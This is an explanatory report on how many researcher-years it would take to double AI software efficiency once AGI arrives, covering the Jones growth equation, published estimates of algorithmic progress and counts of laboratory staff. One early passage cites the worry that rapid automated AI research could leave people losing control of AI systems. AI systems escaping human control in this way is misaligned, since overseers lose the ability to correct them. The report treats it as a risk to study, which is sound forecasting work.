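# How many researcher-years it would take to double AI software when AGI arrives

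## What the estimate asks and which quantities it needs

Doubling AI software means making it twice as efficient, so that the same computing power yields twice as much. AI forecasters want to know how many researcher-years a doubling would take when AGI arrives, where AGI means AI that can do all the cognitive work of human AI researchers. They expect the next doubling to take more work than the last because the easiest ideas tend to be found first, and most of the difficulty is in working out how much more.

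The number of researcher-years matters because it helps determine how long a doubling would take. Suppose (with invented figures) that a doubling takes 10,000 researcher-years and that AI systems do as much work as 100,000 researchers. Simple division gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think one company's AI workforce could do the work of millions of researchers, and they take seriously the possibility that years of progress would then happen in months. They worry that society would have too little time to adapt and that people could lose control of the systems.

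The estimate focuses on software because software can improve without new factories. A better chip takes years to design and manufacture, but a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns.

### The units

"Software" covers every source of AI progress other than more or better computing hardware: training algorithms, model architectures, data, prompting, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary code that lets a model use tools or work through a long task. Software efficiency, which economists call A, is how much AI performance a fixed amount of computing power yields. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they usually measure how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level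 of capability. If last year's model needed 1,000 chips for a month and an equally good one now needs 500 for a month, software has doubled once, and if it needs only 250, software has doubled twice. A 2023 report by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy illustrated five years of progress with a tenfold gain, which is about 3.3 doublings.

That definition covers training a model, not running one. Once AGI exists, doubling the efficiency of *running* it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which directly supports a feedback loop. Doubling the efficiency of *training* lets a company train a better model on the same budget, but it is not obvious how many extra researchers that improvement is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to training efficiency, and admit that the assumption is questionable. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation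 Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, counts a gain in capability as one doubling if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This convention is sensible, but applying it requires a measure of cognitive output. Existing estimates for AI mostly rest on data on training efficiency, because those are the data available.

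A researcher-year is one year of work by a human AI researcher of typical skill, or AI work of equal value. The definition uses value rather than the number of AI copies because the first AGI might need a very long time to match a moment of a person's thought, in which case a thousand copies might amount to a single researcher. If a model is too weak, no number of copies might be enough to match a researcher. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would arguably change very little.

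Research effort is the rate at which a field uses research labour. Some analysts count only people, while others add computing power and AI labour. Cumulative research effort is the total since the field began. A field with 100 researchers in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third has a cumulative effort of 700 researcher-years, more than half of it from the latest year. Recent years typically make up a large share of the total in AI too, because the number of researchers has grown quickly.

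This report uses "AGI" in a narrow sense that comes from AI forecasting. A system that ran a laboratory's whole research programme would qualify even if it could not do manual work. Many people use the word more broadly, for example to mean a machine that can do any job. Cunningham and colleagues' definition also requires AI to match human researchers' improvements *at an equal cost*. An AI researcher that costs a hundred times a human salary would not expand the workforce much.

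### Three papers, then four or eight

Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a worked example in a talk at the AI company Anthropic in September 2023. In the example, a single AGI writes three research papers in three months. The ideas in those papers halve the computing power the AGI needs to run, so the same chips can then run two AGIs.

The next doubling is harder. If it takes four papers, two AGIs working side by side can write them in two months, so the second doubling takes less time than the first even though it needs more work. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress has slowed. The break-even point is six papers, which would take two AGIs three months, the same as the first doubling. Returns diminish in all three cases, but progress accelerates only if the work per doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time. Davidson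 calls the accelerating case "foom" and the slowing one "fizzle".

Forethought takes a similar example further. In the case where progress fizzles out, successive doublings require 2, 6 and 18 papers, so they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months even though the number of AGIs keeps doubling. In the accelerating case, each doubling requires one and a half times as many papers as the one before, but there are twice as many AGIs, so it takes three-quarters as long: 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months, and software efficiency would become infinite. Nobody expects that, so the model must break down before month eight. Forethought expects physical limits to intervene if nothing else does first.

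Even in a fizzle, software may progress quickly at first. When AGI arrives, the research workforce may suddenly grow so much that software quickly doubles several times before progress slows. Davidson thought that even then, software might for a while progress ten times as fast as before.

The example assumes that AGIs never duplicate each other's work, never wait for computing power to run experiments, and never become more intelligent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that a model of this kind describes a labour explosion, with ever more workers of the same quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AGIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

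### The equation

Behind the papers stands an equation from the economics of growth. Charles Jones wanted to repair a family of models in which an economy with more researchers should grow faster, a prediction that did not fit the record of the industrialised countries. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified model, and forecasters have since borrowed its central equation for AI:

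growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, and its growth rate is proportional, such as 5% a month. E is research effort at that moment, for example the number of researchers working. The other three symbols are constants.

- θ (theta) is the general productivity of research. A higher θ makes everything faster, but it has no bearing on whether progress speeds up or slows down.
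- β (beta) is how fast further improvements become harder to find. Each time A doubles, an unchanged team makes progress at 2^(−β) times its former rate. With β = 1 that is half the rate. With β = 0 nothing gets harder, which was the assumption in the economist Paul Romer's model of 1990, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note.
- λ (lambda) is how much a bigger team helps *at the same moment*. Doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 2^λ. With λ = 1 the pace doubles. With λ = 0.5 it rises by only about 40%, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time on coordination.

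Economists call the λ effect "stepping on toes" and the β effect "fishing out", as in a pond.

For many purposes only the ratio of the two exponents matters. This ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort. If software efficiency grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation must also be constant, so the slowdown from rising A must cancel the speedup from rising E. This happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. The ratio r therefore equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

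On such a steady growth path, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort. So r is also the number of software doublings for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and this second reading is the handier one for costs. If a field has already spent C researcher-years, one more software doubling requires the running total to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and therefore

cost of the next doubling = C × (2^(1/r) − 1)

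The example here is a field with 10,000 researcher-years of work so far. The last column of the table below assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, with no duplicated effort (λ = 1).

| r | Cost of each doubling, relative to the one before | Cost of the next doubling | Time per doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 30,000 researcher-years | 2 times as long |
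| 1 | 2 times | 10,000 researcher-years | the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times | about 4,100 researcher-years | 0.7 times as long |

The answers differ by a factor of seven even though the history is the same in every row. Dividing past effort by past doublings is therefore not enough to estimate the next doubling. If software had doubled ten times in this field, each doubling would have taken 1,000 researcher-years on average, but at r = 1 the next would take ten times that. In Davidson's example, if the number of papers needed for a doubling rises from three to four, and by a third again for each later doubling, r is about 2.4. If it rises from three to eight, r is about 0.7.

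The value r = 1 is special only when AI does the research. When humans do it, their number grows for reasons unrelated to software efficiency, such as salaries and university places. When AI does it, research effort rises with software efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets effort E equal to software efficiency A times the available computing power. Substituting this into the Jones equation, with computing power held fixed, makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, this growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r > 1, and falls if λ is smaller.

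So r settles *whether* progress accelerates, but not how sharply. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has r = 2, and so does a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. After each doubling of A, though, the pace rises by about 41% in the former and only 19% in the latter. Anyone who wants a calendar date needs λ as well as r. (Readers who go to the literature should also watch the notation. Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point but is otherwise a different number.)

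It is unclear how well Jones's model applies to AI. Ho and Whitfill stress that he wrote it for whole economies, in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. After AGI, the workforce could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and no one has tested the equation in such conditions. The value of r also depends on what counts as "effort". Chan and colleagues count only labour because they are asking what happens when the stock of chips stays roughly constant. They note that this gives a lower r than counting a simultaneous rise in labour, data and computing power.

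### From growth economics to AI

Economists also took the step from equation to measurement. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared growth in research inputs with growth in results in fields such as computer chips, farming and medicine, and found that steady progress kept requiring more research.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, drew a less gloomy lesson for AI from the same kind of data. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he recalled doing an early version of the analysis about ten years before, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, using figures mainly from Intel and other large chipmakers. He then went through the later published numbers. Over the period in question, the computing power a dollar could buy rose a millionfold, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. A millionfold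 is about 20 doublings and 18-fold is a little over 4, so r is nearly 5. Shulman argued that if the computers themselves had been doing the research, a millionfold increase in the labour supply would have far exceeded the 18-fold increase in the labour required. He therefore disagreed with the many people who see the 18-fold rise as a sign of coming stagnation. His argument assumes that twice the computing power is worth about twice the researchers, and that nothing else runs short.

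Shulman used chips because the data were good, but thought software would matter more because better software makes every chip already in use more productive. Davidson built the idea into a full model of AI progress in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Cunningham and colleagues name that report and a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and co-authors as the foundation of the economic literature on AI that improves itself.

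To estimate the research effort needed to double AI software, a forecaster has to measure how often the software has doubled and how much research effort went into those doublings. These two measurements give an estimate of r, which the forecaster uses to project the effort needed for a doubling when AGI arrives. The projection then needs correcting, because a very large AI workforce would duplicate work and compete for experimental compute (the computing power used to test ideas), and because r may change as software improves. Finally, the forecaster divides the corrected figure by the size of the workforce, as in the five-week calculation above.

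## Measuring how fast AI software has doubled

Researchers count software doublings by comparing how much computation it takes to reach the same level of performance in different years. For training, they usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a computer carries out. A training run has the same number of operations on a slow chip as on a fast one, so this count leaves out gains from better hardware.

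*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed to reach the same accuracy fell only tenfold, over about four years. The dollar figure also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip.

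Researchers state the result either as a yearly factor, such as 3x, or as a doubling time. The conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 ÷ log₂(yearly factor)

where log₂ is the number of doublings that make up the factor. A tripling is 1.58 doublings, so at 3x a year each doubling takes 7.6 months. At 10x a year it takes 3.6 months, and at 1.5x a year 20.5 months.

The choice between these rates greatly affects how many researcher-years the next doubling is estimated to take. In the invented field with 10,000 researcher-years of work so far, if that total doubles every year on a steady growth path, r equals the number of software doublings per year. The formula for the next doubling then gives the researcher-years in the last column below.

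| Yearly gain in efficiency | Doubling time | r | Cost of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | 0.58 | about 23,000 researcher-years |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 1.58 | about 5,500 researcher-years |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 3.3 | about 2,300 researcher-years |

So an analyst who misjudged only the speed of software progress could be wrong by a factor of ten. Published estimates of that speed for AI cover this whole range and more.

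### From image classifiers to language models

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, compared a series of later networks with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They retrained the later networks from open-source code and counted the operations each one used to reach that score. By 2019 the best network used 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which they report as a doubling in training efficiency every 16 months. Over the same years, hardware at the original pace of Moore's law would have improved 11-fold.

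Small choices changed the result a lot. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how strongly a network adjusts itself, which made most of the networks train faster and often raised measured efficiency two to four times. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x. The pace also varied by task. In machine translation, training efficiency rose 61-fold in three years, doubling every six months.

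Retraining every important language model would cost far too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked mostly from published results. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicted the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then fitted an equation for the prediction error, or "loss". In simplified form it is

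loss = a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Making the model larger or adding text lowers the loss, by less and less each time. To account for software progress, they assumed that each year of progress makes a model behave like one that is a fixed percentage larger, and makes the training text behave like a fixed percentage more text.

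Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of effective model size and effective data add. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, then in two years the first would double once and the second twice. Together that would be three doublings of "effective compute", or one every 8 months. Using real data, Ho and colleagues found a doubling every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or 2.7x a year, which later writers usually round to 3x.

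They tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten best gave a similar answer with a wider interval. But the answer may also depend on the method. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier used a statistical model of this kind on image recognition and found a doubling every 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown had found one every 16 months.

As a simple cross-check, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That works out to AI software doubling about every nine months.

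### Higher estimates from newer tests

Predicting Wikipedia text is quite different from what people now want from AI, such as working code or correct answers to science questions. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of such skills, measure these more directly, but models often get nearly full marks within a few years or even months. After that, the test can't show further progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical framework gives every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty score, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. An appendix to a 2026 newsletter post by Anson Ho for Epoch AI lists the results. The main method gives 6x a year, a second statistical method gives 20x, and direct comparisons between models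 centre on 10x but range from 2x to 400x.

The same appendix covers two more estimates from 2025. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker got roughly 3x to 3.5x a year when they tried to separate the contributions of software and computing power to the length of tasks AI can complete. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a more direct method. He chose a capability level, found models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measured the slope of the decline. His median was 16x a year, and his overall guess was 20x.

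Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI post is 10x a year for all training, including the later stages that the older estimates leave out. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Doubling time | Range of yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Training image classifiers | 1.7x | 16 months | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining language models | 2.7x, usually rounded to 3x | 8.4 months | 1.8x to 6.3x |
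| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3.5x | 6.6 months | 2x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 4.6 months | 2x to 50x |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 16x (overall guess 20x) | 3 months (2.8) | 2x to 200x, for the overall guess |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10x | 3.6 months | 2x to 50x |

The ranges for Scher and for Ho's 2026 guess are 80% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals. The narrow interval from 2024 now looks overconfident, because updated data widens it to 1.5x to 64x. The rows are less independent than they look, since Anson Ho worked on three of them and formed his latest guess after reviewing the others. The estimates all suggest that efficiency has at least doubled in a typical recent year, but they don't show whether it grew threefold or tenfold.

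### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from a lack of data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. A trend fitted to only a few models can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold in a year.

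Statistical models smooth out such accidents, but they need their own assumptions. The 2024 model assumes that software quality depends only on the date, as if every developer had equally good algorithms and data at any moment. Whitfill objected that this assumption can bias the result badly in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than the model implies. Bigger budgets and better software have tended to arrive together, so it is hard to tell from the data which one produced a given improvement. Ho and colleagues had listed this problem as a limitation, and Anson Ho now calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating.

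The estimates also cover different parts of the system. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything afterwards, such as teaching the model to follow instructions or to reason before answering. The 2024 estimate deliberately excludes post-training, and the later ones capture only some of it because developers publish little about what it costs. The missing part could be large. Ho and a co-author estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. But those models also cost much more to run because they write out long chains of reasoning.

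In the Epoch AI post, Ho leans towards Beren Millidge's argument that most of the gain in training efficiency came from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient in that time, and Ho doesn't think the two models' algorithms differ enough to explain such a gain. But developers now also filter their text heavily, write synthetic examples for the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on this work.

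Better data counts as software under the definition used here, so estimates should include both the gains from it and the people who produced it. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and its staff do not appear in any AI laboratory's headcount. Leaving them out would make each doubling appear to take fewer researcher-years than it did.

Distillation causes a different problem. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, and the small model then learns much faster than it would alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency because analysts usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation helps developers catch up with existing capabilities, but it doesn't help them improve the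 world's best model on the same budget.

Estimates like Scher's, which track the least compute needed to match an older model, may therefore overstate progress at the frontier. But some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

Catch-up measurements can also underestimate progress. They start when a model first reaches some level of performance, so they miss whatever breakthrough made that level reachable. Hernandez and Brown thought their 44x was an underestimate for this reason. Scaling up the methods that came before AlexNet until they matched it might have taken an enormous amount of compute.

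The choice of benchmark also matters, because developers can tune their models to popular tests without making them much more useful. Ho would lower the estimates slightly for this, though he can't say by how much.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They did so after failing to find which inventions had produced past progress, which would mean a gain in efficiency of about 22,000 times in roughly a decade if the 2024 trend is right.

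They began with a small modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They replaced its improved components with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model needed. Most components improved efficiency by less than 2x. Together, the changes they tested made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after including other researchers' figures for innovations they didn't test, they could account for a total gain of less than 100x.

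Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. To reach a fairly easy target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the budgets of 2023 and arrived at this breakdown:

- 352x from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
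- 3.7x from the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which told developers to use more training text relative to the size of their models
- 2.6x from everything else in their tally, none of which depends on scale

Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year, which is a doubling every 11 months. For a run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by today's standards, the total gain may have been only 20x, so each doubling took more than two years. (Other writers give somewhat different figures for this study. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier, which means doubling times of 20.5 and 9 months.)

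If this is right, AI software has no single doubling time, because the rate depends on the size of the training run and on the model chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large "mixture-of-experts" Transformers, which save computing power by using only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. The series involves no new inventions. The 63% arises only because each model is larger than the last and the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases.

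Computing budgets for notable models have grown about 4x a year, and part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be old ideas working better at larger scale. Dividing research effort by the measured doublings would then credit researchers with gains that came from more computing power, and understate the researcher-years needed per doubling. If AI systems improve software on a fixed stock of chips after AGI, that part of the growth would stop. Ho concludes in the Epoch AI post that existing estimates of the returns to research could be drastically too high.

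Counting only the 2.6x gain that doesn't depend on scale understates what research achieved. It implies a doubling about every eight years, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes as one of several possible rates. But on the breakdown above, a developer with a 2023 budget who switched from LSTMs to Transformers would have needed 352 times less computing power for the same result, which is more than eight doublings from one invention. The breakdown is evidence against smooth progress, however, because the gains without the Transformer come to less than tenfold in eleven years. A forecast for the next doubling therefore depends heavily on whether researchers, human or artificial, find another idea of that kind.

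There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this one study. Its LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend to roughly 100,000 times more compute. Researchers have also spent far less time learning how to scale LSTMs than Transformers, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The tally leaves out improvements in data and all post-training improvements. Ho points out that capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and better data explains that more easily than scale does.

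### Training a model or running one

Nearly all the figures so far are for the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of inference (running a trained model). Tadepalli therefore treats inference efficiency as the right measure for the feedback loop and uses training figures only as supporting evidence.

Training efficiency increases the AI workforce only indirectly, as the equation for loss shows. Some software progress makes a model of a given size behave like a larger one, so developers can reach the same ability with a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. Other progress gets more out of the same amount of training text, which makes training cheaper but leaves the model the same size and just as expensive to run. When Ho and his co-authors tried to separate these effects, most of the gain seemed to come from data, although he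 regards the evidence as weak. If that result holds, most past doublings in training efficiency added few extra copies at a given level of ability, though they still allowed better models.

Data on running costs are scarcer. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found two cases where inference efficiency had doubled every 13 to 15 months, close to their rates for training. For language models, Tadepalli relies on another 2025 study led by Gundlach, *The Price of Progress*, which tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The study uses the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Removing a hardware gain of about 1.3x a year leaves a software gain of 3.2x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. That is a doubling about every seven months, with a range of just over four to about nineteen months.

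The hardware correction is not enough on its own, because raw prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the test and the score. Some of that drop reflects how companies set their prices, and some comes from spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, or distil it from a large one, until it matches a model that costs more to run. By one estimate, making a model ten times cheaper to run in this way takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips could still do this, but it would have to take the chips from other work.

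The 3.2x figure comes from a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, and the rate varies a lot with the score an analyst chooses. Because of these weaknesses, Tadepalli gives it half the weight in a pooled rate and gives the rest to older training data. It is still more relevant here than the 10x figure, because the estimate depends on running efficiency and the 10x figure measures training efficiency. In the invented field, where cumulative effort doubles every year, a gain of 3.2x a year in running efficiency puts the next doubling at about 5,100 researcher-years. The ends of the confidence interval give about 2,900 and 20,000.

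## Counting the research effort behind each doubling

Those figures are based on an assumed total of 10,000 researcher-years. Nobody keeps such a total for real AI research, so an analyst has to estimate it and decide whose work to include, which staff are researchers, and when to start counting.

On a steady growth path, the effort behind a doubling is the number of researcher-years worked while software doubles once, so an analyst who counts twice as many people will estimate twice as much effort per doubling. The growth rate of the workforce determines how quickly that effort rises. If the workforce grows by 50% in the time software takes to double, each doubling takes 50% more researcher-years than the one before.

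### One laboratory, all of them, or everyone

The narrowest count covers only OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill found that its staff grew by 0.85 log points a year from November 2022, when it released ChatGPT. Log points are the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so this is e^0.85, or about 2.3x a year.

Wider counts of laboratory staff give similar rates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model AI research as part of an economy in which progress in one sector helps the others, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* According to Tadepalli, they estimate that headcount at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% (2.4x) a year since ChatGPT's release. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives separate rates for three companies, including Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

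| Whose staff | Yearly growth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since November 2022 | 2.3x | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI laboratories, since ChatGPT | 2.4x | Davidson and colleagues |
| Frontier laboratories, 2023–2025 | 2x to 3x | Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues |
| OpenAI | 2x | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Anthropic | 2.4x | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Google DeepMind | 1.4x | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
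| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 1.23x | Tadepalli, who gives no source |

The growth rates for individual companies are uncertain. Epoch AI's own counts would put OpenAI at 1.7x a year and Anthropic at 3x. Since the end of 2023, media reports have put OpenAI's staff at about half of what market research firms estimate.

The last row of the table is very different from the others, and it raises the question of whether to count outside researchers. OpenAI's researchers often build on academic work. If an analyst counts only OpenAI's staff, the company gets credit for progress that depended on many other people.

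Ho and Whitfill first measured research effort by counting published papers, which includes the work of academics. They took yearly numbers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, using its labels for natural language processing and deep learning. They counted papers rather than authors because some researchers are more productive and publish more. A paper count misses people who train models without writing about it, as well as ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, language models now commonly use "residual connections", which let information skip past layers of a network, and the idea owes a lot to computer vision. But adding all the computer vision papers would include a lot of work that never helped language models. Because of these gaps, Ho and Whitfill added a second measure based on OpenAI, though it also leaves out work done elsewhere.

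Most researchers outside the big companies could also arguably be left out of the count. A method that works in a small academic experiment may fail in a very large training run, so outside ideas may be much less useful than their number suggests. The distribution of computing power doesn't settle whether to count these researchers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of a recent year, but much of the rest runs cloud services and recommendation systems, which contribute little to better language models.

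Which researchers to count depends on whose work the AI workforce will have to replace. If one company's AI researchers keep receiving ideas from universities and competitors, the past work of the company's own staff may be a fair guide to how much work a doubling takes. If the AI researchers improve software far faster than anyone outside can publish, they will have to produce those ideas themselves, so the count should include outside researchers' work too. The second case seems closer to what forecasters have in mind when they imagine years of progress in months.

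### The same progress at two prices

The invented field shows how much this choice matters. Suppose frontier laboratories did 1,000 of its 10,000 researcher-years, and their total grows 2.3x a year while everyone's total grows 1.23x. Running efficiency still improves 3.2x a year, so software doubles about every seven months. In that time, everyone's total grows by 13% and the laboratories' total grows by 66%.

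| Whose work counts | Researcher-years so far | Cost of the next doubling | Cost of the fifth doubling from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | about 1,300 | about 2,150 |
| Frontier laboratories | 1,000 | about 660 | about 5,000 |

Counting only the laboratories halves the estimated researcher-years for the next doubling but more than doubles the estimate for the fifth. The last column can't be right, because the laboratories are part of the field and can't do more work than all of it. At these growth rates, the laboratories would employ more researchers than the whole field in under a year and a half. Either laboratory hiring has to slow down or the field has to grow faster, so an analyst shouldn't extend either trend for long.

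The growth rate of research effort affects the estimate even when the total stays the same. The earlier estimate of 5,100 researcher-years for the next doubling assumed that cumulative effort doubled every year. With the same field and the same software progress, growth of 23% a year lowers the estimate to 1,300.

### Who is a researcher

Data on the number of researchers are poor. The most specific company totals come from trade outlets and cover all staff. DataCentreNews UK lists 6,000 people at Google DeepMind, 1,300 at Anthropic and 900 at xAI. AI Spectrum India repeats these figures and adds 3,000 for OpenAI. The totals probably describe 2025. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* put both OpenAI and Anthropic at "thousands of full-time staff" that year, so the Anthropic figure may be low or out of date.

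The four companies employ 11,200 people in total. If software doubles about every seven months, they put in about 6,700 staff-years per doubling, even without new hires. OpenAI's staff alone would account for about 1,800. If only a third of the 11,200 do research (an invented share), each doubling takes about 2,200 researcher-years. These estimates for the same doubling differ almost fourfold, and none of them includes academic researchers.

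Even the better databases can't remove this uncertainty. Epoch AI looks for reports of full-time, permanent staff, which leaves out part-time data contractors, and it warns that its sources don't measure staff consistently. For Google, it counts only the main AI division. When companies haven't reported recent numbers, Epoch AI has assumed in its own analysis that staff kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. A forecaster who treats those estimates as new evidence of growth would partly be measuring that assumption.

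Growth in total staff also increasingly reflects hiring in sales. Epoch AI found from job postings that the share of Anthropic's open positions in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% in one year, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to 28%. If the sales share of Anthropic's whole staff had risen the same way while the company grew 2.4x, the number of people in other jobs would have grown only 2x. The real effect is smaller, because the mix of open positions changes faster than the mix of existing staff. Counting only "technical staff" wouldn't fully solve the problem, since much of the new hiring is for engineers who help customers use AI.

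A headcount also treats all researchers as equal. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. An analyst could weight researchers by pay or seniority, but the companies don't publish that breakdown. If the mix of skills stays the same, weighting changes the number of researcher-years but not its growth rate. But if a laboratory's first employees were exceptional and its later ones closer to average, headcount overstates how fast effort grew.

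### When to start the clock

If research effort has always grown at the same rate, the starting date matters mainly when growth is slow. The share of all past work that falls within the last T years is

share = 1 − e^(−gT)

where g is growth in log points a year. At 0.85 log points, OpenAI's rate, 92% of the work ever done falls within the last three years, so an analyst could ignore everything earlier with little harm. At 23% a year the share is only 46%, and leaving out the earlier work would cut the total by more than half.

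Real effort hasn't grown so steadily. Suppose a field grew 23% a year for decades and then, after a breakthrough product, 2.3-fold a year for three years. Yearly effort would rise more than 12-fold, but cumulative effort would rise only about fourfold because it includes the earlier decades. An analyst who used recent hiring to estimate the growth of cumulative effort would greatly overstate it, and would therefore overestimate the work each doubling took.

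Effort and software progress should also be measured over the same period, and often they aren't. Tadepalli compares staff growth since late 2022 with gains in running efficiency from April 2024 to November 2025, and acknowledges the mismatch. It is worse to combine hiring since ChatGPT with the training-efficiency trend that Ho and colleagues measured from 2012 to 2023, because those periods barely overlap.

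### Adding chips and AI labour

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and they have had much more of it each year. Cunningham and colleagues propose a broader measure that combines three inputs: people, experimental compute, and the computing power that runs AI systems as research workers. They weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

growth of research effort = sum of (share of spending × growth of input)

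These weights make sense because a company wants the most progress for its money. If another dollar spent on chips would help more than another dollar spent on people, the company should move money from salaries to chips until an extra dollar helps equally on either. At that point, if chips take two thirds of the budget, 1% more chips raises research effort by about 0.67%, and 1% more people raises it by about 0.33%. Companies sometimes misjudge these returns, and then the budget shares reflect only what their managers believed.

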